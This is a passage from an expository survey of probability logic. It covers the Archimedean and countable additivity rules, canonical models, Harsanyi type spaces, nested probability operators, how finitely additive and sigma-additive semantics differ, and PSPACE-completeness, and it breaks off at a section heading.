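One might blame the thresholds 1/n and hope that a language with only finitely many thresholds would be compact. Zhou (2007), in *Complete Deductive Systems for Probability Logic with Application to Harsanyi Type Spaces*, proves that this hope fails. A small counterexample needs only the thresholds 0, 1/2 and 1. It consists of these formulas, for all natural numbers i and j with i ≠ j:

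- P>0 p₀
- P=1 ¬(pᵢ∧pⱼ)
- P=1 ¬(pᵢ∧q)
- P=1/2 (pᵢ∨q)

In any model, each pᵢ has probability 1/2 − P(q). Since the pᵢ are mutually exclusive and there are infinitely many of them, this probability must be 0, which contradicts P>0 p₀. However, a finite subset that mentions only p₀, …, p_N and q has a model. One such model assigns probability 1/(2N+2) to each of p₀, …, p_N, probability 1/2 − 1/(2N+2) to q, and the remaining weight to a world where all of them are false.

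Both counterexamples depend on a strict inequality. *Probability Logic* proves compactness for finitely additive models of a positive fragment, in which negation cannot be applied to probability operators. For formulas without nesting, the idea is to take models of larger and larger finite subsets of the given formulas and choose a subsequence along which the probability of every sentence converges. The limits are again finitely additive, and they preserve bounds of the form "at least s" but not always strict ones, since a limit of positive numbers can be 0.

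### Refuting T with the Archimedean rule

With the Archimedean rule, T yields a contradiction in a few kinds of step:

1. For each n, weak ordering turns the premise P<1/n α into P≤1/n α.
2. By definition, P≤1/n α is the formula P≥1−1/n ¬α.
3. We now have ¬α with probability at least 1 − 1/n for every n. The Archimedean rule with s = 1 gives P≥1 ¬α, which is P≤0 α. The formula A in the rule can be any tautology.
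4. Non-negativity gives P≥0 α. Together with P≤0 α this is P=0 α, which contradicts the premise ¬P=0 α.

Steps 1 and 2 occur once for each n, so the proof is infinitely long, though every formula is finite. A proof is a sequence of formulas whose positions are countable ordinals: the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, …, then ω, which comes after all of them, then ω+1, and so on. Here the lines for steps 1 and 2 fill positions 0, 1, 2, …, and P≥1 ¬α is at position ω.

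### Extending a consistent set

A set is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Strong completeness follows if every consistent set has a model. If T does not prove A, then T together with ¬A is consistent by the deduction theorem. A model of this larger set makes T true and A false, so A is not a consequence of T.

The deduction theorem is also why the Archimedean rule has a formula A in front of the arrow. Suppose a proof with an extra premise C applies the rule to the formulas A → P≥s−1/k α. Moving C into these formulas gives (C∧A) → P≥s−1/k α, which are again premises of the rule.

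The first step in building a model is to enlarge the consistent set until it contains each formula or its negation. Lindenbaum's method lists all formulas as A₀, A₁, A₂, … and, taking them in order, adds Aᵢ if the result is consistent and ¬Aᵢ otherwise. If proofs are finite, the union of all the stages is consistent, because a proof of a contradiction from the union would use only finitely many of its formulas, and some stage would already contain them all.

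This argument fails when proofs can be infinite. If the list has an unlucky order, the method adds ¬P=0 α first and later, one after another, all the formulas P<1/n α. Every stage is consistent, but the union contains T.

The remedy applies when Aᵢ has the form B → P≥s γ, with s > 0, and is inconsistent with the current stage. We then add ¬Aᵢ and also ¬(B → P≥s−1/n γ) for some n, so that the probability of γ falls short of s by more than 1/n. A suitable n always exists. If every n led to an inconsistency, the stage together with ¬Aᵢ would prove B → P≥s−1/n γ for every n. By the Archimedean rule it would then prove Aᵢ, which contradicts ¬Aᵢ.

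The formula ⊤ → P≥1 ¬α, where ⊤ is a tautology, appears at some finite position in the unlucky list. When the method reaches it, ¬P=0 α is already in the set, so the method rejects the formula and adds one equivalent to P>1/n α for some n. By then it has accepted only finitely many of the formulas P<1/m α, and it rejects every later one with m ≥ n.

The union of the stages contains every formula provable from it, as we can check by going through a proof line by line. Axioms and modus ponens work as in ordinary logic. If the Archimedean rule yields B → P≥s γ, then the union already contains all the rule's premises. If the union lacked the conclusion, some stage would have added ¬(B → P≥s−1/n γ) for some n, contradicting one of these premises. Since the union never contains both a formula and its negation, it is consistent.

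The device also works for other rules with infinitely many premises. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) applies it to a logic with several such rules. Whenever the construction rejects a formula that one of these rules could have produced, it adds the negation of one of the rule's premises. The logic of *A Probabilistic Logic Between LPP1 and LPP2* (2022) mixes base sentences with probability formulas. Like the linear language, it has a strongly complete infinitary system, and its satisfiability problem is still in NP.

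### Reading off a model

Let T* be the resulting maximal consistent set, which contains exactly one of A and ¬A for every formula A. It determines a model, the canonical model, as follows:

- **Worlds.** In the non-iterated logic, the worlds are all models of the base logic. For classical logic these are the valuations, and each valuation corresponds to a maximal consistent set of propositional sentences, those it makes true. If operators can be nested, the worlds are the maximal consistent sets of the whole language, and each has its own measure.
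- **Algebra.** The measurable sets are the events [α], for all sentences α.
- **Measure.** μ([α]) is the supremum, or least upper bound, of the numbers s for which P≥s α belongs to T*.

We need a supremum because the thresholds are rational but probabilities can be irrational. For example, T* may contain P≥s α for every rational s below 1/√2 and P<s α for every rational s above it. The measure of [α] is then 1/√2.

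A formula P≥s α should be true in this model exactly when it belongs to T*. If it belongs to T*, then μ([α]) ≥ s by definition. Conversely, if μ([α]) > s, then T* contains P≥r α for some r > s, and hence P≥s α. If μ([α]) = s with s > 0, then T* contains P≥s−1/k α for every k ≥ 1/s, and the Archimedean rule is needed to derive P≥s α. Without the rule, T* could contain all these formulas together with P<s α, and no real value of μ([α]) would satisfy them all.

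The measure is well defined because equivalent sentences have provably equal probabilities. To see that it is finitely additive, let [α] and [β] be disjoint, with measures a and b.

- The sum is not too large. For all rational numbers r < a and s < b that are at least 0, T* contains P≥r α and P≥s β. Since α and β exclude each other, it also contains P≥1 ¬(α∧β). Lower additivity gives α∨β a probability of at least r + s. Since r and s can be as close to a and b as we like, μ([α∨β]) is at least a + b.
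- The sum is not too small. If μ([α∨β]) were greater than a + b, we could choose rational numbers r > a and s > b with r + s < μ([α∨β]). T* would contain P<r α and P<s β, so by weak ordering and upper additivity it would contain P<r+s (α∨β). But T* also contains P≥r+s (α∨β), because r + s is less than the supremum for α∨β.

If a or b is 0, the first argument still works with r or s equal to 0.

The additivity axioms concern two sentences at a time, and the events [α] form an algebra that need not be a σ-algebra. No step of this proof deals with infinite unions, so the proof yields only a finitely additive measure on that algebra.

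That is enough for the non-iterated logic over classical logic, because the extension theorem makes the system strongly complete for both semantics. The extension theorem needs compactness, but with nested operators the worlds are maximal consistent sets of a logic that is not compact. Zhou shows that in the canonical model whose worlds are all the maximal consistent sets that respect the Archimedean rule, the measures are finitely additive but not always countably additive. Ikodinović and colleagues prove that a complete system for all σ-additive models also needs a countable additivity rule.

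### Finitary systems for single formulas

Infinite proofs are needed only when the set of premises is infinite. Fagin and colleagues' system for their language of linear inequalities uses finite proofs. It combines the laws of finitely additive probability with all valid formulas about linear inequalities. A single formula without a model reduces to linear systems without solutions, which can be refuted using the formulas about inequalities, so the system is weakly complete.

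Heifetz and Mongin (2001), in *Probability Logic for Type Spaces*, obtain a finitary system without linear inequalities in the language. The system is for type spaces, models from game theory in which every player has, at each world, a probability measure on the worlds. Robert Aumann had proposed axioms for these models, but they do not imply that if two exclusive sentences have probabilities at most r and at most s, their disjunction has probability at most r + s. Heifetz and Mongin prove this with a model whose probabilities include infinitesimals, in which Aumann's axioms hold but this law fails.

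A rule based on counting completes the system. Suppose it is provable that every world belongs to as many of the events [φ₁], …, [φₘ] as of the events [ψ₁], …, [ψₙ]. Then the probabilities of the φs and those of the ψs have the same sum. Lower bounds on the probabilities of all the φs and upper bounds on those of ψ₂, …, ψₙ therefore give a lower bound on the probability of ψ₁.

We can apply this to the earlier example in which p∨q, p∨r and q∨r are certain. The number of true sentences among p, q and r always equals the number of true sentences among "at least one of them is true", "at least two are" and "all three are". These last three have probabilities of at least 1, 1 and 0, so the probabilities of p, q and r add up to at least 2. If p and q each have probability at most 0.6, then r has probability at least 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, which rules out the proposed value of 0.6.

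Heifetz and Mongin prove completeness one formula at a time, restricting the language to finitely many sentences for each. The canonical model is then finite, and a theorem about linear inequalities provides its measures. They leave open whether Aumann's axioms plus the missing law are already complete.

Zhou replaces the counting rule with a version of the Archimedean rule whose infinitely many premises must all be theorems. This rule cannot be applied to the members of an infinite set such as T, so the system is only weakly complete. *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces* (2014) uses a rule of this kind and describes the infinitely many premises as seemingly unavoidable, but Zhou's earlier thesis shows how to avoid them for theorems.

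The idea came from a conjecture by Lawrence Moss. For any formulas A and P≥r α, we can compute a number ε > 0 such that if A → P≥r−ε α is a theorem, then so is A → P≥r α. One premise then does the work of infinitely many. Zhou's value is

ε = 1/(4ⁿ (q!)ⁿ).

Here q is the least common denominator of the thresholds in the two formulas, and n is the number of maximal consistent sets in a finite part of the language. That part has the same atomic propositions and nesting depth as the two formulas, and its thresholds are multiples of 1/q.

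For formulas without nesting, such an ε exists because the models of A correspond to solutions of linear systems. In each system, the lowest value that the probability of α can reach or approach lies at a corner of the region of solutions, and Cramer's rule limits the size of that value's denominator. If the value is below r, it is therefore below r by at least some fixed amount, and any smaller ε works. In the modus ponens example, the lowest probability for q is 0.4. Any threshold r that is a multiple of 1/10 and exceeds 0.4 does so by at least 0.1, so a proof that q has probability at least r − 0.01 establishes that it has probability at least r.

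Zhou instead solves the systems by Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes one variable at a time, and concludes that some solution consists of multiples of 1/(2ⁿ (q!)ⁿ). This is false when, for example, q is 2 and every three of four mutually exclusive sentences have a total probability of 1/2. Each of the four must then have probability 1/6, which is not a multiple of 1/2ᵐ for any m. The result still holds for formulas without nesting, because n is so large that Zhou's ε is far below what the argument from corners requires.

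ε is tiny even in the simplest cases. With one atomic proposition p and thresholds that are multiples of 1/10, the probability of p can equal one of 11 thresholds or lie in one of the 10 gaps between them, and p itself can be true or false. This gives n = 42 and ε less than 10⁻³⁰⁰, although any ε below 0.1 would work. Zhou keeps the infinitary rule in the rest of the thesis because it is more natural and easier to use.

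## What happens when probability statements are themselves given probabilities?

Let p again be "the coin lands tails", for a coin that may be counterfeit. The formula P≥0.8 P≥0.6 p means that P≥0.6 p has probability at least 0.8, so P≥0.6 p must define an event, the set of worlds where it is true. A model of PL has a single measure, which makes P≥0.6 p true or false in the model as a whole. For nested formulas, the probability of tails must vary from world to world, so each world needs its own measure.

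### A measure at every world

The iterated logic has a single layer of formulas:

A ::= b | ¬A | A ∧ A | P≥s A

Here b is a basic formula of the base logic. The grammar allows nesting and also mixtures such as p ∧ P≥0.4 q, which PL excludes. Kokkinis calls this logic PPL. When the base logic is classical, PPL is LPP₁.

A model has a non-empty set U of worlds. Each world w has an evaluation of the basic formulas and a probability space ⟨W_w, H_w, μ_w⟩ with W_w ⊆ U. The formula P≥s A is true at w if the set of worlds in W_w where A is true has μ_w-measure at least s. The model must be measurable, meaning that this set belongs to H_w for every formula A and every world w. Kokkinis uses σ-additive measures in this definition, while *The Complexity of Probabilistic Justification Logic* (Kokkinis 2017) uses finitely additive ones.

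A model for the coin can have five worlds. World o represents the view of someone who is unsure about the coin. In each of the other four, the coin is either biased or fair and lands either heads or tails, with one world for each combination.

| World | p | Probability of p at this world | Weight that o gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| biased, tails | true | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| biased, heads | false | 0.6 | 0.32 |
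| fair, tails | true | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| fair, heads | false | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The measures at the two biased worlds give 0.6 to the first row and 0.4 to the second. The measures at the two fair worlds give 0.5 to each of the last two rows. The formula P≥0.6 p is therefore true at exactly the biased worlds. These have total weight 0.8 at o, so P≥0.8 P≥0.6 p is true at o. But P≥0.6 p is false at o, because p has probability 0.48 + 0.1 = 0.58 there.

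In this table, the probability of p at o is the average of the probabilities that p has at the other worlds, but the definition doesn't require this. If o gave weight 0.8 to "biased, heads" and 0.2 to "fair, heads", then P≥0.8 P≥0.6 p would still be true at o, although p would have probability 0 there. Ensuring that the probability at a world equals this average requires an extra condition on the models.

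Measurability is also harder to ensure than in PL, where it is enough to check the atomic propositions. Suppose the worlds are the natural numbers, the algebra consists of the finite sets and their complements, and p is true only at world 0. Let every even world assign probability 1 to world 0, and every odd world assign probability 1 to world 1. The event [p] is in the algebra, but P≥1 p is true at exactly the even numbers, a set outside the algebra, so P≥0.5 P≥1 p has no truth value.

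### Type spaces

Game theorists use nearly the same models. In the 1960s, John Harsanyi introduced type spaces to describe players who lack information about a game and about one another's beliefs. A type space has a set of worlds, one σ-algebra shared by all of them, and a map T for each player. The map sends each world w to a σ-additive measure T(w) on the σ-algebra, called the player's type at w. It must be measurable, which means that for every event E and every rational r, the worlds where T(w)(E) ≥ r form an event. Zhou describes type spaces as quantified versions of Kripke structures, which link each world to the worlds that count as possible there.

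In an example from Zhou's thesis, two players each toss a coin and see only their own result. Player 1's coin is fair, and player 2's coin is twice as likely to land heads as tails. Suppose both coins land heads. Player 1 then gives probability 2/3 to "both heads" and 1/3 to "player 1 heads, player 2 tails". If player 2's coin had landed tails, player 2 would give probability 1/2 to "both tails". Player 1 therefore gives probability 1/3 to the statement that player 2 gives probability 1/2 to "both tails", although player 1 knows that "both tails" is false.

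Every formula defines an event because T is measurable and [P≥r A] is the set of worlds w where T(w)([A]) ≥ r. Kokkinis's definition is looser, since it lets each world have its own σ-algebra and requires only that formulas have probabilities, but the same sets of formulas are satisfiable. To turn an iterated model into a type space, let T(w)([A]) be the μ_w-measure of the part of [A] that lies in W_w. The events [A] form an algebra, and T is measurable on it because [P≥r A] is itself one of these events. If the measures are finitely additive, this is a finitely additive type space. If they are σ-additive, Carathéodory's theorem extends them to the smallest σ-algebra containing these events, and the monotone class lemma shows that T remains measurable. Every formula keeps its truth value at each world.

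Computer scientists use type spaces with one map T to describe systems that change state at random. Kozen, Mardare and Panangaden call these spaces Markov processes in *Strong Completeness for Markovian Logics*. Here T(w)(E) is the probability of moving from state w to a state in E. The formula P≥0.8 P≥0.6 p is true at w if, with probability at least 0.8, the next move leads to a state from which the following move has probability at least 0.6 of reaching a state where p is true.

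### A set of formulas that separates the two semantics

Nesting ends the agreement between finitely additive and σ-additive models on infinite sets of formulas. In *Probability Logic*, Pourmahdian and Zoghifard give an example that needs only one atomic proposition p. It uses these formulas:

- E is P≤0 p ∨ P≥1 p, "p has probability 0 or 1".
- Cᵢ is P≥1/2ⁱ p ∧ P≤1−1/2ⁱ p, "the probability of p lies between 1/2ⁱ and 1 − 1/2ⁱ".

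So C₁ means that p has probability exactly 1/2, C₂ that its probability lies between 1/4 and 3/4, and C₃ that it lies between 1/8 and 7/8. The set is

Σ = { P≤0 E } ∪ { P≤1/2 Cᵢ : i = 1, 2, 3, … }.

For the coin, Σ describes someone who is certain that the probability of tails is neither 0 nor 1, but who also thinks, for every ε > 0, that there is at least a 50% chance that this probability is within ε of 0 or 1.

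Every finite subset of Σ has a model with two worlds, a and b. Let k be the largest index i in the subset, and let p be true at a and false at b. The measure at a gives weight 1/2 to each world. The measure at b gives a positive weight below 1/2ᵏ to a and the rest to b. Then p has probability 1/2 at a and a positive probability below 1/2ᵏ at b. E is false at both worlds, so its probability at a is 0. For i ≤ k, the formula Cᵢ is true at a and false at b, so its probability at a is 1/2. Every formula in the subset is therefore true at a.

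**Σ has no σ-additive model.** Suppose Σ is true at a world w of such a model.

1. The probability of p at any world is 0, or 1, or a real number strictly between them. In the last case it lies between 1/2ⁱ and 1 − 1/2ⁱ for some i. So the events [E], [C₁], [C₂], … together cover all worlds.
2. Each of the events [C₁], [C₂], … contains the one before it. By σ-additivity, the measure of their union at w is the limit of their measures, which is at most 1/2.
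3. Since [E] has measure 0 at w, the set of all worlds has measure at most 1/2 there. But this measure must be 1.

**Σ has a finitely additive model.** The construction uses an ultrafilter, which sorts all sets of natural numbers into "large" and "small" ones. For each set, exactly one of the set and its complement is large. Any set that contains a large set is large, and so is the intersection of two large sets. By the axiom of choice, we can choose an ultrafilter in which every finite set, including the empty set, is small. Giving large sets measure 1 and small sets measure 0 defines a finitely additive measure, because two disjoint sets cannot both be large, since their intersection is empty, and the union of two small sets is small, since its complement is the intersection of two large sets.

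The worlds are the natural numbers, and p is true only at world 0. At each world n ≥ 1, the measure is uniform on the numbers from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, so p has probability 1/2ⁿ. At world 0, the measure is the one from the ultrafilter. This gives:

| Formula | Worlds where it is true | Probability at world 0 |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 |
| Cᵢ | 1, …, i | 0 |

All of Σ is therefore true at world 0. Viewed from that world, the model amounts to the fair infinite lottery, with ticket n standing for the hypothesis that p has probability 1/2ⁿ.

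The ultrafilter is convenient because it makes every set of worlds measurable, but the example doesn't depend on the axiom of choice. We can restrict all the measures to the finite sets and their complements, and use at world 0 the measure that gives 0 to finite sets and 1 to their complements. This model is also measurable. As n grows, the probability of any finite set under the uniform measure at world n tends to 0, and that of its complement tends to 1. So for every event X in this algebra and every r, the set of worlds where X has probability at least r is finite or has a finite complement.

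σ-additive models therefore have more logical consequences than finitely additive ones, since Σ entails a contradiction only over the σ-additive models. *Probability logic of finitely additive beliefs* gives a system that is strongly complete for the finitely additive type spaces, so Σ is consistent in that system. Refuting Σ formally requires an additional rule.

### Why the compactness argument breaks down

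The extension theorem for non-nested formulas relied on compactness, which means that if infinitely many events named by propositional sentences cover another such event, finitely many of them do. This fails for nested formulas. The events [E], [C₁], [C₂], … cover all the worlds of any model, but a world where p has probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ lies outside [E], [C₁], …, [Cₖ]. A finitely additive measure can therefore give each of these events a small probability without violating any law about finitely many events.

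In the propositional lottery we repaired the measure by adding the valuation that makes every pₙ false and giving it all the weight. The corresponding repair here would add a world where p has a positive probability smaller than 1/2ⁿ for every n. No real number has this property, so no such world exists.

Kozen and colleagues make this precise for the formal system by considering maximal sets of formulas whose finite subsets are all consistent. These sets form a compact space, and the argument from the propositional case works there. But some of them are inconsistent as wholes, because the Archimedean rule derives a contradiction from infinitely many of their members. One such set contains ¬P≤0 p together with P≤1/2ⁱ p for every i. The worlds of the canonical model are the consistent sets, so the compact space has points that are not worlds. In the ultrafilter model, the formulas that have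 probability 1 at world 0 form one of these inconsistent sets. The σ-additive measure that corresponds to world 0 therefore gives weight 1 to a point that is not a world.

Accepting only sets that respect the Archimedean rule does not exclude Σ. The set of all formulas true at world 0 of the ultrafilter model contains Σ, so it has no σ-additive model, but it respects the rule because the rule is sound for finitely additive models. Zhou proves that consistent sets closed under the rule need not have σ-additive models, and compares this to a result of Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet in game theory. We can describe a player's beliefs explicitly by listing their beliefs about the game, then about the other players' beliefs, and so on. Heifetz and Samet showed that all the levels of such a list can be coherent with one another although no type in a σ-additive type space has those beliefs.

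### One believer or several

Game theorists usually add the condition that players are certain of their own beliefs. If P≥s A is true at a world, so is P≥1 P≥s A, and if P≥s A is false there, P≥1 ¬P≥s A is true. If there is only one player, this condition removes the difference between the two semantics.

At any world w, every formula that begins with a probability operator then has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. For example, P≥0.8 P≥0.6 p is true exactly when P≥0.6 p is. Inside an operator, we can therefore replace such a formula by its truth value at w until no nesting is left. *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces* calls this a de-nesting property. The extension theorem then gives a σ-additive measure for the resulting formulas. We take all valuations as worlds and assign this measure to each of them. Since all worlds have the same measure, the player in this new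 model is also certain of their own beliefs, and the valuation of w satisfies the same formulas as w did. A set of formulas about one such player thus has a σ-additive model whenever it has a finitely additive one. Σ has neither kind of model, because if p has probability x at w, then one of E, C₁, C₂, … is true at w and so has probability 1 there, which contradicts Σ.

With two players, Ann and Ben, the finitely additive and σ-additive semantics differ again. Let the inner operators of Σ express Ben's probabilities and the outer ones Ann's. The proof that no σ-additive model exists still works, because it uses only the σ-additivity of the outer measure. For a finitely additive model, take two worlds for each number n ≥ 1, one where the coin lands tails and one where it lands heads. Ben knows n and gives tails probability 1/2ⁿ. Ann has the same beliefs at every world, those of the fair lottery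 on the numbers n. Both are certain of their own beliefs, and Ann's beliefs about Ben's satisfy all of Σ.

The same paper finds a similar jump in the size of the canonical model. If the language has finitely many atomic propositions and finitely many thresholds, this model is finite for one player, but for two or more players it has as many worlds as there are real numbers.

### Which fragments are compact

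The full language is not compact under either semantics, as the earlier counterexamples show. Those counterexamples rely on negated probability statements, so Pourmahdian and Zoghifard restrict negation to atomic propositions. Without general negation, "at most" is no longer definable from "at least", so they treat P≤r as a separate operator. A formula is positive if it is built from atomic propositions and their negations with ∧, ∨, P≥r and P≤r. It is basic if it is positive and contains no P≤r.

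| Formulas allowed | Finitely additive models | σ-additive models |
|---|---|---|
| all nested formulas | not compact | not compact |
| positive formulas | compact | not compact |
| positive formulas without nesting | compact | compact |
| basic formulas | compact | compact |

Σ consists of positive formulas, so it accounts for the failure in the second row. The third row follows from the second by the extension theorem.

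For basic formulas, Pourmahdian and Zoghifard construct a σ-additive model of a set of formulas A₁, A₂, A₃, … from models of its finite subsets. Let Mₖ be a model with a world where A₁, …, Aₖ are true. An ultrafilter, which specifies which sets of numbers k count as large, combines the Mₖ into one model, their ultraproduct. Its worlds are sequences that choose one world from each Mₖ, and two sequences count as the same world if they agree for a large set of k. An event in the ultraproduct is formed from one event in each Mₖ, and its probability is the limit of their probabilities. This limit is the number that, for every ε > 0, is within ε of the probabilities for a large set of k. Unlike an ordinary limit, it always exists. Every decreasing sequence of non-empty events of this kind has a common member, so the limits can be extended to a σ-additive measure.

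If a formula has probability at least r in almost all the Mₖ, the limit of its probabilities is also at least r. But the limit can reach a threshold that none of the Mₖ reached, which makes a formula true at worlds where it was false before. Basic formulas stay true, because an event that grows still has probability at least r. An "at most" formula can become false, as the two-world models of Σ show. Let Mₖ give p the probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ at world b. The ultraproduct also has two worlds, but p has probability 0 at b, so E is true there. At world a, E has probability 0 in every Mₖ but 1/2 in the ultraproduct, which violates P≤0 E.

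Positive formulas are compact over finitely additive models for a different reason. Every positive formula corresponds to non-strict linear inequalities, so there is a highest probability that finitely many such formulas allow for a formula A, and it is attained. If they rule out a probability of at least r for A, this maximum is below r, so they also rule out a probability of at least r′ for some r′ smaller than r. This fact replaces the Archimedean rule. The worlds of the model are the maximal sets of positive formulas whose finite subsets are all satisfiable, and each world determines probabilities as in the canonical model. These probabilities are defined only for events that positive formulas name, a family closed under union and intersection but not complement. A theorem of Smiley, Horn and Tarski extends them to a finitely additive measure on the algebra that these events generate,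 and another result of Horn and Tarski extends that measure to all sets of worlds.

*Strong Completeness of Coalgebraic Modal Logics* (2009) obtains compactness in another way, by allowing only operators for "probability exactly r". Negation is unrestricted, but probabilities must be rational, and some events may have no probability. The language can express that a die shows six with probability 1/6 but not that an event has positive probability. Denying "exactly r" for every rational r is consistent in this logic, because the event may have no probability. The events that have probabilities need not be closed under intersection, since the probabilities of two events do not determine that of their intersection. These models differ considerably from probability spaces, so the result doesn't settle the choice between the two semantics for the full language.

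### Single formulas and their complexity

No finite set of formulas can distinguish the two semantics as the infinite set Σ does, because every nested formula satisfiable in either semantics has a finite model, and finite models are σ-additive. To build a finite model, suppose A is true at a world w, and let B₁, …, Bₘ be the formulas directly inside the outermost probability operators of A. They have 2ᵐ possible combinations of truth values. The probabilities of these combinations at w solve a system of linear inequalities, as in the non-iterated case, and some solution gives positive weight to at most |A| combinations, where |A| is again the number of symbols in A. Each combination with positive weight is a formula with less nesting than A, so we can build a finite model for it in the same way. Adding a new world with the right evaluation and weights joins these models into a model of A.

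The chosen combinations must be satisfiable. For example, P≥0.7 p and P≥0.4 ¬p cannot both be true, so a solution that gives weight to this combination is useless. Kokkinis avoids this by using a theorem on linear systems whose new solution is positive only where the old one was. Every combination that receives weight therefore had positive probability at w, and so is true somewhere in the original model. Merging worlds keeps their total number to at most 2^|A|.

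The two semantics therefore have the same satisfiable formulas and the same valid formulas. Chopoghloo, Heidarpoor and Pourmahdian (2024), in *Dynamic Probability Logic*, prove the finite model property for a richer language that has both the nested operators and an operator ○ for "at the next moment". Their models have a measure at each world and a function that maps each world to its successor. Their axioms and rules are also sound for finitely additive measures, so any formula with a finitely additive model is consistent and, by their theorem, has a finite model. No single formula can therefore distinguish the two semantics in this language either.

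But finite models of nested formulas can be very large. Suppose a formula requires that q₁ has probability 1/2, that with probability 1 the next world gives q₂ probability 1/2 and keeps the truth value of q₁, and so on up to qₙ. Its length grows only polynomially with n, but any model needs at least 2ⁿ worlds, one for each combination of truth values. So a model can no longer serve as a short certificate, as it could for PL.

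Kokkinis shows that satisfiability can still be decided with a polynomial amount of memory. Following an idea that Fagin and Halpern had sketched, the algorithm explores the finite model one branch at a time:

1. Choose truth values for the atomic propositions and the outermost probability formulas that make the given formula true.
2. Guess at most |A| combinations of the formulas inside these operators, with their weights, and check the linear inequalities.
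3. Test each combination for satisfiability by the same procedure, and erase the work on it before turning to the next.

Each round removes one level of nesting, so the algorithm never stores more rounds than the formula has levels. Guessing is not essential, because an ordinary algorithm can also solve, in polynomial memory, any problem that a guessing algorithm can solve in polynomial memory.

No substantially better algorithm is likely, because the problem is PSPACE-complete. Kokkinis proves this by translating formulas of the modal logic D, whose satisfiability problem is known to be PSPACE-complete. In D, every world has at least one world accessible from it, and □A is true at a world if A is true at all worlds accessible from it. The translation replaces each □ by P≥1. A satisfiable formula of D has a finite model, which becomes a model of the translation if each world gives equal probability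 to the worlds accessible from it. Conversely, a finite model of the translation becomes a model of the original formula if we count the worlds with positive weight as accessible, because a formula then has probability 1 exactly when it is true at all accessible worlds.

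## Which proof rule makes a logic fit the σ-additive models?

The set Σ has a finitely additive model but no σ-additive one. All the axioms and rules given so far are sound for finitely additive measures, so no proof from them can refute Σ. A system for the σ-additive models needs a further rule that fails in some finitely additive model.

A list of laws in Zhou's thesis points to it. For an event U, let B(r, U) be the set of worlds where U has probability at least r. In every type space, B obeys two laws about limits:

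- **Thresholds.** If the numbers r₁, r₂, r₃, … increase to r, then the intersection of the events B(rₙ, U) is B(r, U).
- **Events.** If the events U₁ ⊇ U₂ ⊇ U₃ ⊇ … have the intersection U, then the intersection of the events B(r, Uₙ) is B(r, U).

The Archimedean rule expresses the law for thresholds, which holds for every real-valued measure. The law for events needs σ-additivity and fails in the infinite lottery, and so far no rule of the system corresponds to it.

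### The countable additivity rule

Goldblatt (2008), in *Lindenbaum's Lemma As An Axiom For Infinitary Logic*, formulates the missing rule for sequences of formulas:

If φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … together prove ψ, then the formulas P≥r (φ₀∧…∧φₙ), for all n, together prove P≥r ψ.

In Zhou's version, if a set Φ is closed under conjunction and proves φ, then the formulas P≥r ψ, for all ψ in Φ, together prove P≥r φ. The two versions are equivalent in a countable language. If we list Φ as φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, …, each conjunction φ₀∧…∧φₙ belongs to Φ. Conversely, any finite conjunction of members of a sequence follows from φ₀∧…∧φₙ for some n, so it is at least as probable.

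The conjunctions are essential. For a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" each have probability 1/2, but together they prove a contradiction, which has probability 0.

To see that the rule is sound, suppose that ψ is a consequence of φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, …, and let Uₙ be the event [φ₀∧…∧φₙ]. These events decrease, and ψ is true at every world in their intersection. At a world where every Uₙ has measure at least r, the intersection also has measure at least r, because by σ-additivity its measure is the limit of the measures of the Uₙ. Hence P≥r ψ is true there.

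The rule adds nothing when finitely many members of Φ prove φ. Their conjunction ψ then belongs to Φ and also proves φ, so P≥r φ already follows from P≥r ψ. Since propositional logic is compact, this is always the case for propositional sentences, which agrees with the extension theorem. The rule matters only when proving φ needs infinitely many premises, which can happen with nested formulas.

The full rule follows from one of its special cases. If the formulas φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … prove a contradiction, then their finite conjunctions cannot all have probability at least t, for any t > 0. To derive the full rule from this, suppose that Φ proves φ, that every ψ in Φ has probability at least r, and that φ has probability less than r. By the Archimedean rule, the probability of φ is at most r − t for some t > 0. Each formula ψ∧¬φ then has probability at least t, which the special case rules out because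 these formulas together prove a contradiction.

### Refuting Σ

The set Σ consists of P≤0 E and the formulas P≤1/2 Cᵢ for i = 1, 2, 3, …. Here E means that p has probability 0 or 1, and Cᵢ means that the probability of p lies between 1/2ⁱ and 1 − 1/2ⁱ. The refutation has three steps.

1. The formulas ¬C₁, ¬C₂, ¬C₃, … together prove E. By ¬C₁, the probability of p is not exactly 1/2. If it is less than 1/2, then ¬Cᵢ implies that it is less than 1/2ⁱ. This holds for every i, so the Archimedean rule yields P≤0 p. If it is more than 1/2, then it is more than 1 − 1/2ⁱ for every i, and the rule yields P≥1 p.
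2. Each conjunction ¬C₁∧…∧¬Cₙ has probability at least 1/2. By definition, P≤1/2 Cₙ is the formula P≥1/2 ¬Cₙ, and ¬Cₙ implies ¬C₁, …, ¬Cₙ₋₁.
3. The countable additivity rule therefore yields P≥1/2 E, which contradicts P≤0 E.

In the finitely additive model of Σ, each ¬Cᵢ has probability 1 at world 0, while E has probability 0, so the countable additivity rule must fail there.

Without the rule, the system is therefore not strongly complete for σ-additive models. Kozen and colleagues credit this result to Zhou and Ying's *Approximating Markov processes through filtration* (2012).

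### The finitely additive counterpart

Without the countable additivity rule, the system fits the finitely additive models exactly. *Probability logic of finitely additive beliefs* (Zhou, 2010) proves that the axioms of finite additivity and the Archimedean rule are strongly complete for finitely additive type spaces. The paper also covers players who are certain of their own beliefs by adding the two halves of that condition as axioms.

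This simpler proof theory has a drawback for game theorists, who would like a universal type space, into which every type space maps in exactly one way that preserves all probabilities. Such a space contains every belief that a player in some type space could hold. For σ-additive measures a universal space exists, and Zhou's thesis describes it as a canonical model whose worlds are the maximal sets of formulas that have σ-additive models. The 2010 paper proves that the canonical space for finitely additive beliefs is not universal. The probabilities of all formulas also uniquely determine a σ-additive measure on the σ-algebra that the formulas generate, whereas a finitely additive measure can often be extended to a larger algebra in many ways, as the set of even-numbered lottery tickets showed.

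### Uncountably many instances

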